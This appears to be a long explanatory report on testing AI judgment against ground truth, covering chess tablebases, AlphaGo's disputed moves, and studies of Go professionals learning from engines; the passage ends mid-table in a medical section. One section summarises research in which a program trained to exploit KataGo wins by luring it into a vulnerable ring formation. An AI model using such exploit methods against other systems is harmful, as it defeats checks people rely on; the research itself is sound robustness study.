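Eight-piece endings have about ninety times as many positions as seven-piece endings, roughly 3.8 × 10¹⁶. By early 2026 Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas had published tables for some of them on the chess site Lichess. The tables cover positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can get past the other to promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending that is already solved, so a program can solve these positions without first solving all the other eight-piece endings.

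The partial tables contain only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games, because at least one such pair of pawns usually survives that long. The restriction also means that the programmers don't have to assume that pawns always become queens. To solve an ending with several pawns in full, a program needs the results for every piece a pawn could become. For one ending, Lichess counts 175 other eight-piece endings that the program would need. That assumption would cut the number to eight, but it would make some results wrong, and the table would no longer be a proof.

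Lichess does not expect a complete set of eight-piece tables soon. By June 2026, a programmer who posts as syzygy had reported two finished eight-piece tables in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*. One covers the unlikely case of six knights against a lone king.

Even experts on endgame tables had expected the longest eight-piece win to pass 1,000 moves, because the record had grown so quickly with each added piece. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that the longest win Bourzutschky found in the endings without pawns takes 584 moves.

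Chess starts with 32 pieces, and Friedel recalls Thompson estimating that storing a complete solution would take the matter of a planetary system. An engine is therefore the best available judge for most of a game.

### Engines where no table exists

An engine searches ahead from a position and gives an evaluation, usually a number for how large one side's advantage is. To test that judgment against a table, the tester switches off the engine's own access to tables, gives it positions that the table covers, and looks up the result before and after each move the engine picks. A move that turns a won position into a drawn one is a mistake, whatever the engine's evaluation was. The tester can also check whether the engine rates won positions clearly higher than drawn ones.

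Engines still fail some of these tests. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position that Black can win. Without the eight-piece table, the engine rated Black only slightly better, and a player relying on it might have concluded that there was no win. Lichess gives another example, a 1976 game that Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew. The partial tables show that White had a win, which Lichess calls tricky to find even with an engine's help.

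These mistakes have very little effect on how often an engine wins. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a member quotes the score of 50,000 fast games between two copies of the engine Stockfish, only one of which could use the six-piece tables. The copy without tables scored 49.82%, which puts it 1.26 rating points behind. The margin of error is 1.46 points, so the games do not clearly show a difference.

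An engine can therefore misjudge particular endings with almost no effect on its results. This means that a superb record over thousands of games is weak evidence that the engine is right about one disputed position, and somebody has to examine the position itself to find out.

The checks also cover only positions with few pieces. An engine that does well in those positions may do better or worse in the middle of a game, where the board is crowded and different errors are possible. Trusting its evaluation of a position with twenty pieces means assuming that it is just as reliable there, and that assumption can't be tested against a table.

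In 2006, Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess engine Crafty to compare the world champions of different eras. For each move a champion played, they subtracted Crafty's evaluation of that move from its evaluation of its own first choice. They scored each champion by the average difference per move. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, had the lowest average.

Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions it was grading. When a champion and Crafty disagreed, the champion was often right and lost points for it. This is the same problem the report began with, except that the fallible labeler is now an engine instead of a human.

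Guid and Bratko answered that a weak judge can still correctly rank players stronger than itself. The earlier calculation of agreement with imperfect labels shows why. Suppose each position offers two plausible moves, and the engine picks the better one 70% of the time. Player A finds the better move 90% of the time and player B 80%, and their errors are independent of the engine's.

- A agrees with the engine in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of positions.
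- B agrees with the engine in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of positions.

The engine still ranks A above B, even though both players are stronger than it is. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to four, so detecting it takes more positions. Any engine that is right more than half the time would rank them in the same order.

The argument depends on the errors being independent, so a champion whose style suited Crafty could have scored better than he deserved. Capablanca also tended to reach simple positions, where anyone makes fewer mistakes, and Guid and Bratko tried to correct for this. When they later repeated the comparison with different search depths and stronger engines, the rankings were broadly similar. This makes it less likely that a quirk of Crafty's produced the order, although a preference shared by all the engines could still have done so.

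The method also produces only the ranking, so it gives no reason to side with Crafty over Capablanca on any particular move where they disagreed.

The best-known misjudgment of a position in a match between a person and a machine came in 1997, in the second game of Kasparov's rematch with IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move because he thought he was lost. By the next day, analysts had found that he could have moved his queen to e3. This gives up a bishop, but his queen then threatens to check Deep Blue's king endlessly, which is a draw.

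Deep Blue won the game under the rules, since a player who resigns loses, but the result was misleading as a verdict on the final position. It showed that Kasparov believed he was lost, partly because he respected the machine's play and assumed it would not have allowed such an escape. An observer who took the result as proof that Deep Blue had a winning position would have been relying on the judgment of one of the two players.

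The analysts' conclusion that Kasparov had a draw is less certain than a result from a table. He resigned with twenty pieces on the board, far more than any existing table covers. They base it on a search by people and engines for a way for White to escape the checks, which found none. Kling and Horwitz had the same kind of evidence for their draw.

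## Settling a dispute by winning games: AlphaGo's unconventional moves

People can't settle a dispute over a move in the middle of a Go game by looking it up in a table, because the full board allows about 10¹⁷⁰ positions (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). When AlphaGo played moves that professionals thought were bad, people had to judge them by who won, what top players did afterwards and how stronger programs evaluated the position. For the most famous of these moves, the evidence supports AlphaGo's choice but not the popular story about the move.

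### Territory, influence and the edge of the board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds the opponent's stones removes them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets extra points because Black moves first. In the Seoul match White got 7.5, and the half point ruled out ties.

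*Territory* is area that a player has securely enclosed. *Influence* is the effect of a player's stones on the area around them, which may help the player gain territory later or fight there. Players can count territory but have to estimate influence, and most of the arguments about AlphaGo's moves were over that estimate.

A stone's distance from the edge matters a great deal. Stones on the third line from the edge enclose a modest territory, while stones on the fourth line have more influence toward the center. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes a saying about both lines, which adds that "on the second line there is only defeat". Corners are the easiest places to enclose territory because two edges form part of the boundary. Over centuries, players have worked out standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that give each side a fair share.

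### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, on about 30 million positions from games on an online server, using the human player's next move as the label. The network gave each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind then improved a copy of it by having it play against itself, and used positions from self-play games to train a value network, which estimated each side's chance of winning. An engine's estimate of that chance is its *win rate*.

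During a game, the search repeated these steps many thousands of times:

1. Follow a line of promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined.
2. Estimate the chance of winning there by averaging the value network's figure with the result of a quick simulated game.
3. Add the estimate to the running average of every move on the line.

AlphaGo then played the move that the search had tried most often. In step 1, the search preferred moves with a high average so far, plus a bonus for moves it had neglected:

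bonus = *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of times the search has passed through the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried the move, and *c* is a constant. An untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of only 0.01*c* after 10,000 passes, but 0.1*c* after a million. The search can therefore still try a move that few humans would play, and the move's results then count for more and more. The human games determined where the search looked first, but a good result could keep it exploring other moves.

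Analysts now usually check old games with KataGo, a free program written by David Wu. Its network also suggests likely moves and estimates the chance of winning to guide a search, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, it learned from self-play. It also predicts the final margin, so an analyst can see how many points a move loses as well as how much it changes the win rate.

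### Move 37

In the second game, on March 10, 2016, AlphaGo played Black. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth, a move called a *shoulder hit*. A shoulder hit pushes the opponent's stone toward the edge, giving up territory there in exchange for influence on the outside. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, says that Go players learn to play it only on the third or fourth line. On the fifth line, it appears to give away too much territory.

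Silver recalls that some players thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. On the English broadcast, Michael Redmond placed it on his demonstration board and then moved it, as if he had misread the position. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. DeepMind's staff could not tell whether the move was good either. Marc Lanctot, who was watching in the company's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that Lucas Baker was explaining the game to the room when the move took him aback and he paused. The people watching there spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go.

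DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. This was the policy network's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move, not of how good the move was or how likely AlphaGo was to win. A recent KataGo network, which learned from self-play, gives the same move about 25% before any search. That doesn't conflict with AlphaGo's figure, because the KataGo network predicts which moves a strong program's search will favor rather than which moves humans will play.

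Lee resigned after 211 moves and said he had never felt ahead. Professionals quickly revised their opinion of the move. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, first said it was not a human move and then called it beautiful. Lee later said the move had changed his mind about whether the program could be creative. Hassabis calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

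KataGo rates move 37 as very good, but rates some of Black's other options about as highly. Its estimate of Black's chance of winning hardly changes with the move or during the next two or three, and Lee's reply was also fine. Judging by the analysis of this much stronger program, the commentators who suspected a mistake were wrong, but the analysis doesn't support the claim that the move won the game. The stone's usefulness a hundred moves later is weak evidence for that claim, because if AlphaGo had played elsewhere, the game would have gone differently and other stones would have been useful.

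### Move 78

Lee lost the third game too, and with it the match. In the fourth, on March 13, he had White and was behind when he played move 78, wedging a stone between two black ones near the center. Gu Li, a Chinese 9 dan commentating on the game, called it a divine move. DeepMind said AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing this move, too, at about 1 in 10,000, so it had explored few replies to it.

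Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70% chance of winning, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. He had been right to trust the program's evaluation over a professional's in the first game, but in the fourth the same kind of evaluation was badly wrong for several moves. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. Fortune (2016) reports that Hassabis praised Lee's play and told reporters the loss would help the team find weaknesses in the program.

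Stronger engines have since found a reply to move 78 that keeps Black ahead. By their analysis, Lee was still losing after he played it, but the right reply was difficult to find and AlphaGo missed it. The praise was still partly right, because when every move loses against perfect play, the best choice is the one the opponent is most likely to answer wrongly, and Lee found such a move.

The two moves also take different skills to judge. Judging move 37 means broadly estimating its influence over the next fifty to a hundred moves, which Go programs now do far better than people. Whether move 78 works depends on calculating a sharp local fight exactly. This is the programs' weakest area, and professionals occasionally out-calculate them, although the programs are still better on average. A program's evaluation of move 37 therefore deserves more trust than its quick evaluation of a position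 like the one after move 78, where an analyst should let the search run longer and check the critical lines.

### The early corner invasion and the second line

A player often claims a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from the two edges cross. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point. In the textbook sequence, the invader gets the corner while the other player builds a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Players had long considered this a bad trade for the invader in the opening, when most of the board is empty and a wall has the most influence.

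AlphaGo invaded early anyway, but it skipped the last exchanges of the textbook sequence. Baker and Fan explain that this leaves the corner slightly less secure, but the invader can still finish the sequence later or escape along the side, and the opponent gets only moderate influence. Experts had thought poorly of the early invasion because they expected the invader to play the full sequence. AlphaGo's games showed that the invader didn't have to, though they didn't settle whether the full sequence was a bad trade.

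By April 2017, at least one professional had tried the new version in an official game, and it later became a routine opening move. The Korean professional Kim Ji-seok also won a game using one of AlphaGo's variations in a complicated corner sequence called the Magic Sword. Most players would have rejected the variation because it lets the opponent build a powerful wall.

Professionals' adoption of these moves is useful evidence because they risk games and prize money on them. But this evidence is not fully independent of the program. Many professionals tried the moves because AlphaGo had played them, and a player who has studied a new sequence with an engine can win because the opponent has not studied it.

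In another game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which seemed to go against the saying. The stones gained four points of territory and made White strong on the outside, but they also kept White's groups apart. AlphaGo gradually wore down White's influence from the top and bottom until it had a winning advantage. The saying is still good advice in most positions, but this game shows that a player should not use it to reject such a move without looking further. Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, told DeepMind that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore".

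AlphaGo Zero's self-play supported part of what human players had worked out over centuries. Silver says that the program, which had seen no human games, discovered the standard human corner sequences during training and later dropped some of them in favor of its own.

### From a won game to a good move

Suppose a disputed move leaves its player with a 55% chance of winning if it is sound and a 45% chance if it is not. An observer who starts at 50% on whether the move is sound, and then sees the player win, should move only to 55%. One win is very little evidence about one move, because each side in a Go game makes a hundred or more other moves that also affect the result.

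More games from the same position would help. If two players are equally strong and a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, the expected score after 400 games is two standard errors above even. If the move raises the chance only to 51%, reaching two standard errors takes about 10,000 games. A move like move 37 barely changes the win rate, so no realistic number of games between humans could show whether it was the best choice.

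Game results are much better evidence of which player is stronger. The Seoul match alone was not overwhelming evidence, because a given player would win at least four out of five games against an equal nearly 19% of the time. Around the start of 2017, an improved AlphaGo beat top professionals 60 times in a row in fast online games. A player who was only their equal would do that about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Such a streak would be unlikely if AlphaGo's true winning rate against these opponents, in games that fast, were below 95%.

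A player with that record must choose better moves on average, which is a reason to give its evaluations more weight than a professional's. But it can still be wrong about a particular move, as AlphaGo was at move 79. Analysts can check a disputed evaluation by giving the program more time and by running a different program. They have done this for move 37 with programs much stronger than the one that played it, and the case for the move rests mainly on those evaluations. AlphaGo's win also helped the case, because it gave people a reason to take such programs seriously.

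The check is not fully independent, because most strong Go programs use the same basic design and learn from self-play. They may therefore share mistakes, much as chess writers once shared Kling and Horwitz's mistake.

### Why some good moves looked slack

Commentators often criticized AlphaGo for moves that gave up points late in a game. Professionals usually treat a lost point as a mistake, but AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning, by any margin. Suppose that it has two choices:

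| Move | Likely results | Average margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Wins by 20 points 90% of the time, loses by 10 otherwise | 17 points | 90% |
| Safe | Wins by 1.5 points 97% of the time, loses by 1.5 otherwise | 1.4 points | 97% |

AlphaGo would choose the safe move over the aggressive one because it maximizes its chance of winning, not its margin. A commentator counting points would see it give away more than fifteen. In 2017 it won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point. This is the smallest possible margin, but it is a poor measure of how close the game was.

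Some of AlphaGo's "mistakes" were therefore disagreements about the goal. KataGo can help distinguish these moves from real errors, because a safe move loses points without lowering the win rate, while a real error lowers both. AlphaGo's moves from the end of a game it was winning easily are also poor models for students, since many of them gave away points for safety it hardly needed.

The same goal produced very poor play when AlphaGo was behind. Late in the fourth game against Lee, it made several moves that could work only if Lee missed an obvious reply. When every move is likely to lose, small errors in the estimates can decide which one looks best. A search based on win rate may then choose a trick that has almost no chance of working over a sound move that loses by less.

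### Positions where a superhuman engine fails

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings strong enough to beat any professional. It did not play good Go in general. It won by drawing KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved.

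Longer searches made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and strong amateur player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a Go server. The attack also won some games against other engines without retraining, so a second engine used to check KataGo's evaluation might have made the same error.

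*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add hand-built examples of the ring to its training. The second was to train a KataGo network against a series of new attackers, and the third was to train another program with a different kind of network. These defenses stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, respectively. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

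The professionals who lost to Go programs had almost never played for such positions, so the programs' records against them did not reveal the weakness. A winning record measures strength in the positions that the opponents reach. It supports the engine's evaluation of move 37, because that position came from an ordinary game between strong players, but it gives much less support to the engine's evaluation of a position built to deceive it.

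In a few positions, researchers can check KataGo against a proof. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) used puzzles from the end of the game, when safe stones have divided the board into separate regions. A solver can work out each region and combine the results to find the exact score and the best moves. This is the nearest thing in Go to testing a chess engine against an endgame table. The tester still has to decide what counts as an error, since an engine that is ten points ahead can give up one point and still win. The puzzles also come long after the stage of the game when moves like move 37 are in dispute.

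### What two extra stones revealed

Handicap games also measure an engine's strength. The weaker player takes Black and starts with extra stones. Two stones are worth about 17 to 19 points. In casual games with a minute per move, the engine FineArt gives professionals two stones and still wins about 90% of the time, according to a discussion published by the game designer Frank Lantz.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting with two extra stones. KataGo surprised Shin with an early move in the first game and won easily, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026). Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

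Shin had five hours of thinking time per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports. In the second game, Shin opened with a very long standard corner sequence. It filled a large part of the board while reducing his lead only slightly, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing.

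PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits Shin's two-stone handicap. The match shows that under these time limits, KataGo's advantage over the best human player was not clearly more than two stones, though three games are too few to measure it closely. The result does not establish that Shin could beat KataGo on equal terms, which no professional has come close to doing by ordinary play.

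The match also shows that a win rate can be right about who is ahead and still be a poor forecast of what happens when a person plays the rest of the game. At the start of the third game, Shin's two stones gave him a lead of 18.5 points and a win rate of 99%, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. If he had really had a 99% chance in each game, he would have lost at least one of the three only about 3% of the time. FineArt's opponents start with a similar lead and usually lose. The win rate is roughly the chance that an engine would win from that position against an engine of equal strength.

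## Checking whether experts improved: professional Go since 2016

If Go programs judge positions better than professionals, professionals who learn from the programs should play better. Their results test the programs' judgment over thousands of games instead of on a single famous move. If the advice were bad, players who followed it would tend to lose to those who ignored it.

The fact that players adopted the new moves is weaker evidence, because players sometimes follow authority. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example from 1996, when Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticized a move in a popular opening. The move soon vanished from professional play, despite its respectable record.

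More wins would be better evidence, but they can't show whether professionals as a group have improved. Every game between two professionals has a winner and a loser, so their average winning rate is 50% however well they play. Researchers can instead compare players who learned a lot from engines with players who learned less, or use an engine to grade every move. Most of the evidence comes from graded moves.

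### The Decision Quality Index

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, score each move with a Decision Quality Index (DQI):

DQI = 100 − (win rate after the engine's best move − win rate after the move played)

Suppose KataGo gives Black a 52% chance of winning after the move KataGo prefers and 48.5% after the move Black played. Black's move is 3.5 percentage points worse, so its DQI is 96.5. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100. Other studies report only the gap between the player and the engine, so a smaller gap is equivalent to a higher DQI.

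The index can mislead when used to compare different stages of a game. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale reports that their engine gives White a 60% chance of winning from an empty board with 7.5 bonus points but 44% with 6.5, so one point is worth 16 percentage points. A player whose chances have already fallen to 10% can lose at most 10 percentage points on the next move. The index works better for comparing the same stage in different years.

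### What the graded moves show

Shin, Kim and colleagues graded 5.8 million professional moves, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. Adjusted for who was playing, move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–2017.

They also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not yet in their database. After the engines arrived, these novel moves came earlier in the game, and their quality rose more than that of other moves. Before the engines, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they still scored lower, but only by 0.09 points.

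Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) looked more closely at the timing in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the engine Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. The gap between the professionals' moves and the engine's averaged 3.52 percentage points. It barely narrowed after March 2016, when players could study AlphaGo's moves. It narrowed much more after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available and players could see the moves it had considered, the win rate of each and the continuation it expected.

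Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals needed to see the engine's reasoning and not only its moves. The timing also fits the simpler explanation that AlphaGo's published games covered relatively few positions, while a player with Leela Zero could analyze any position.

South Korea's compulsory military service, which lasts 18 to 24 months for men, offered a comparison group because players in the army had little access to engines. After Leela Zero's release, the gap narrowed for players outside the army but stayed roughly flat for those serving. Soldiers also get less ordinary practice, but that was true before the release, so it doesn't easily explain why only the other players improved. The main weakness is that soldiers could play at most about one tournament a month, which makes their results noisy and a small improvement hard to detect.

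*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games, played in several countries from 2015 to 2019. The first freely available engine stronger than professionals came out in February 2017. Before then, players' moves averaged 2.47 percentage points of win probability below Leela Zero's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players also matched Leela Zero's first choice more often and made fewer large mistakes.

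Players under 27 improved more than older players, which fits the idea that younger players used the engines more. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals. That suggests practice against a computer was not enough, and that the quality of its advice mattered.

### Where in the game the gains stop

Shin, Kim and Kim number each player's moves separately, while the other two studies number both players' moves together. Move 50 in Shin, Kim and Kim is therefore about move 100 in the other two.

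| Study | Whose moves it numbers | Where it finds gains, in moves of the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues (2021) | Each player's own | Up to about move 100, and none from there to about move 280 |
| Shin and colleagues (2023) | Both players' together | Up to move 50, in data that end at move 60 |
| Choi and colleagues (2025) | Both players' together | Largest in the first 30 moves, with a shrinking average as later moves are added |

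The 2023 paper stops at move 60 on the grounds that the 2021 paper found learning was concentrated before then. But the gains reported in the 2021 paper run to about move 100, nearly halfway through an average professional game of 216 moves.

Choi and colleagues estimate that younger players improved more than older players, by 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but by only 0.050 over the first 180. Multiplying each figure by its number of moves gives 6.1 and 9.0 points, so about two-thirds of the younger players' extra improvement came in the first 30 moves. This fraction is rough because some games end before move 180.

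Players could have improved somewhat after move 100 even though the results there are flat. Better openings leave the players closer to even, and a one-point mistake lowers win rate more in a close game than in a lopsided one. So players could be losing fewer points per move late in the game without narrowing the gap in win rate. Researchers could check this by grading moves in points, which KataGo also estimates.

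### The memorization dispute

Players might have improved their scores just by memorizing the engines' opening moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways in 2023:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the database, so players were unlikely to have memorized the position. These moves improved too.
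- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, which should have taken the player out of any memorized line. The replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database, dated just before the engines arrived, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

The blogger tuesdaybornwhale argues that these tests rest on a misunderstanding of how Go players memorize. Go players memorize local sequences in the corners, not whole positions as chess players can, and the corners have little effect on one another early in the game. If players know ten sequences for each corner, the four corners can combine in 10,000 ways. Most of those combinations won't appear in any database, even though the players have memorized every part. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the full sequence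 was new by move 7, but both players were still playing memorized local moves at move 36.

The same objection applies to moves that differ from the engine's first choice. Early in a game, the engine often rates more than ten moves about equally, and strong players know many of them. A player can therefore depart from the first choice, or answer an opponent who has, and still be playing from memory.

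The blogger says that a typical tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and that later decisions matter more. On this view, professionals have copied the engines' openings but have not improved at the later play that usually decides the game.

This objection seriously weakens all four tests, because each identifies memorized play by a whole-board sequence or by the engine's first choice. Shin, Kim and colleagues conclude only that memorization cannot be the whole explanation. According to the blogger, they also concede in their appendix that their measure of novelty is rather simple for Go. In the 2021 paper, Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that players improved little later in the game because those positions are more complex and vary more between games. That would make later play harder to learn by any method, including memorization.

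Other evidence supports part of the objection. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that professionals now spend less time on standard corner patterns and more on the later stages of the game, as they would if they had prepared the corners in advance. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how often professionals since 2016 have made mistakes that lost more than three points while the game was still close. They made almost none in the first 40 moves. The rate was about 5–10% between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15% between moves 170 and 190, so most of the room for improvement is after the opening.

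But the blogger also misreads the 2021 paper's count, saying that the improvement ends at move 60. Memorized corner sequences are a less convincing explanation for gains between moves 60 and 100, where the blogger says local positions become complex and connected. Players may have learned to judge positions better in general, or their preparation may lead to middle-game positions that they find easier to play. The move grades can't distinguish between these explanations.

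Players' accounts suggest that what they learn from AI falls somewhere between memorizing moves and understanding the reasons for them. The forum thread *Article* (Matovic, 2026) quotes a magazine interview in which one top player describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling" more than reasoning through each move. The Go professor Nam Chi-hyung says in the same interview that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves.

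A chess experiment by Schut and colleagues tested learning more directly. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and kept those that were uncommon in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, which they could not have done by memorizing the earlier solutions.

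Four players are too few to show how well grandmasters in general would learn, and some of the gain could have come from practice with this type of puzzle. The answers were also scored against AlphaZero's own choices, so the grandmasters' scores show that they learned to choose more like AlphaZero, which is an improvement only if AlphaZero was right.

### The engine as its own yardstick

The Go studies have the same problem. If Leela Zero overrated some opening and professionals copied it, their grades from Leela Zero would rise even as their play got worse. Shin, Kim and Kim acknowledge in a footnote that by an "optimal" move they mean the best one the engine can find, which may not be the true best.

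Players who learned from Leela Zero also improved when graded by KataGo, a different engine, so they didn't just pick up Leela Zero's peculiarities. This check is only partial, because the two engines may share mistakes, as may the programs that analysts used to check move 37.

Memorization matters less for whether the machine's recommendations were right than for whether people learned to judge for themselves, because a memorized move can still be a better move. Researchers need the results of games to check whether the moves are better without relying on an engine's grades.

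Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because the younger group was gaining experience while its opponents aged. After adjusting for rankings, the individual players and other factors, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points and attributed about a fifth of that to better opening moves.

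They also found that players won more often in games where the engine graded their openings more highly. An extra percentage point of average quality over a player's 15 opening moves went with a 2.6-point higher chance of winning. This supports the engine's grades, because the rules of Go determine the winner. But the effect is much smaller than the grades imply. If a player loses one percentage point less on each of 15 moves, the engine's estimate of their chances ends up 15 points higher. Human players make many mistakes after the opening, and these can easily reverse a small early lead.

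At that rate, the average improvement of 0.756 points would be worth about two extra wins in a hundred games against an equal opponent who had not improved. A difference that small would take about 2,500 games to reach two standard errors. Even the 2.6-point figure may be too high, since a player in good form probably plays both the opening and the rest of the game better.

Live in the Future reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chooses the engine's preferred move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. This is a rougher indication of whether professionals improved, since Shin might have agreed with the engine more than others even without studying it.

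Game results therefore partly answer the objection. They make it unlikely that the engines' opening advice is bad overall, but the measured benefit is small, and players who study engines may differ from others in ways the adjustments don't account for. The results also don't show that an engine is right about any particular opening, such as the early 3-3 invasion.

### Changes in style and variety

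Professional play had started to change before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when many unsettled groups and areas depend on one another. They added stones to the board at random and recorded how KataGo's predictions of who would control each area shifted together. Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since.

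Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to older programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, which judged moves by the results of many randomly simulated games. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in moves after Crazy Stone's 2015 release. Something other than superhuman advice may have started the change, so simply comparing games from before and after 2016 could overstate AlphaGo's effect.

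Professionals' games are now more like engines' games in their level of tension, but higher tension is not a sign of better play. Beginners' games and games of random moves both have far more tension than professionals' games.

Professionals also use a narrower range of corner patterns. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues tracked the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before the engines, the four most common patterns made up 8–13% of those played. Afterwards, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The most common pattern of the engine era had almost never appeared before, but soon accounted for 18.7%.

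This narrowing is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin, Kim and colleagues found. Many players were using the same few new corner patterns, but when they first adopted them, they produced whole-board sequences that were not in the database.

Engines seem to have reduced variety in the corners but not in the first two moves of the game. Beheim analyzed more than 118,000 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that variety in these two moves was lowest in 2012, four years before the Seoul match, and rose moderately when the engines arrived. The mix of opening moves changed unusually fast around 2018, but the rate of change then returned to its earlier level.

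The engines are harder to check because professionals' play has become less varied. Before 2016, professionals had formed their opinions without superhuman engines, so a disagreement with an engine could expose a mistake on either side. Professionals who have since learned the same patterns from similar engines may share the engines' mistakes, and they play fewer alternative moves that could reveal them.

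## Settling a dispute by what happened to the patient

When a radiologist and a program disagree about a mammogram, what happens to the patient later often shows which was right. Analysts checking AlphaGo's moves had to rely on other Go programs that might share its mistakes, but whether a tumor grows doesn't depend on what the radiologist or the program thought of the scan. Patient outcomes are therefore among the best independent checks on a claim that a model judges better than doctors. They can take years to appear, though, and they don't always measure what matters to the patient.

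### Comparing the disputed cases

To compare a model with clinicians in this way, researchers do roughly the following:

1. Give the clinician and the model the same cases and record what each decides. In screening, the decision is whether to *recall* the patient, meaning to call her back for more tests.
2. Freeze those decisions. Nobody may change them after learning an outcome, and nobody may adjust the score above which the model recalls a patient.
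3. Wait for a biopsy, a period of follow-up or a death to show who had the disease.
4. Look at the cases on which the clinician and the model disagreed, and count how often each was right.

Fixing the radiologists' readings and the AI system's cutoff before anyone sees the outcomes prevents either side from benefiting from hindsight. A radiologist who knows where a tumor appeared can often find a faint trace of it in the old scan, and a developer who has seen the outcomes can pick the cutoff that favors their system.

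In an invented example, a clinician and a model judge the same 10,000 screening scans. The model alone recalls 300 patients, of whom 30 have cancer. The clinician alone recalls another 300, of whom 12 have cancer. Both recall a further 200, of whom 40 have cancer. Neither recalls the remaining 9,200, of whom 8 are later found to have cancer.

| Who recalled the patient | Patients | With cancer | Without cancer |
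|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Model only | 300 | 30 | 270 |
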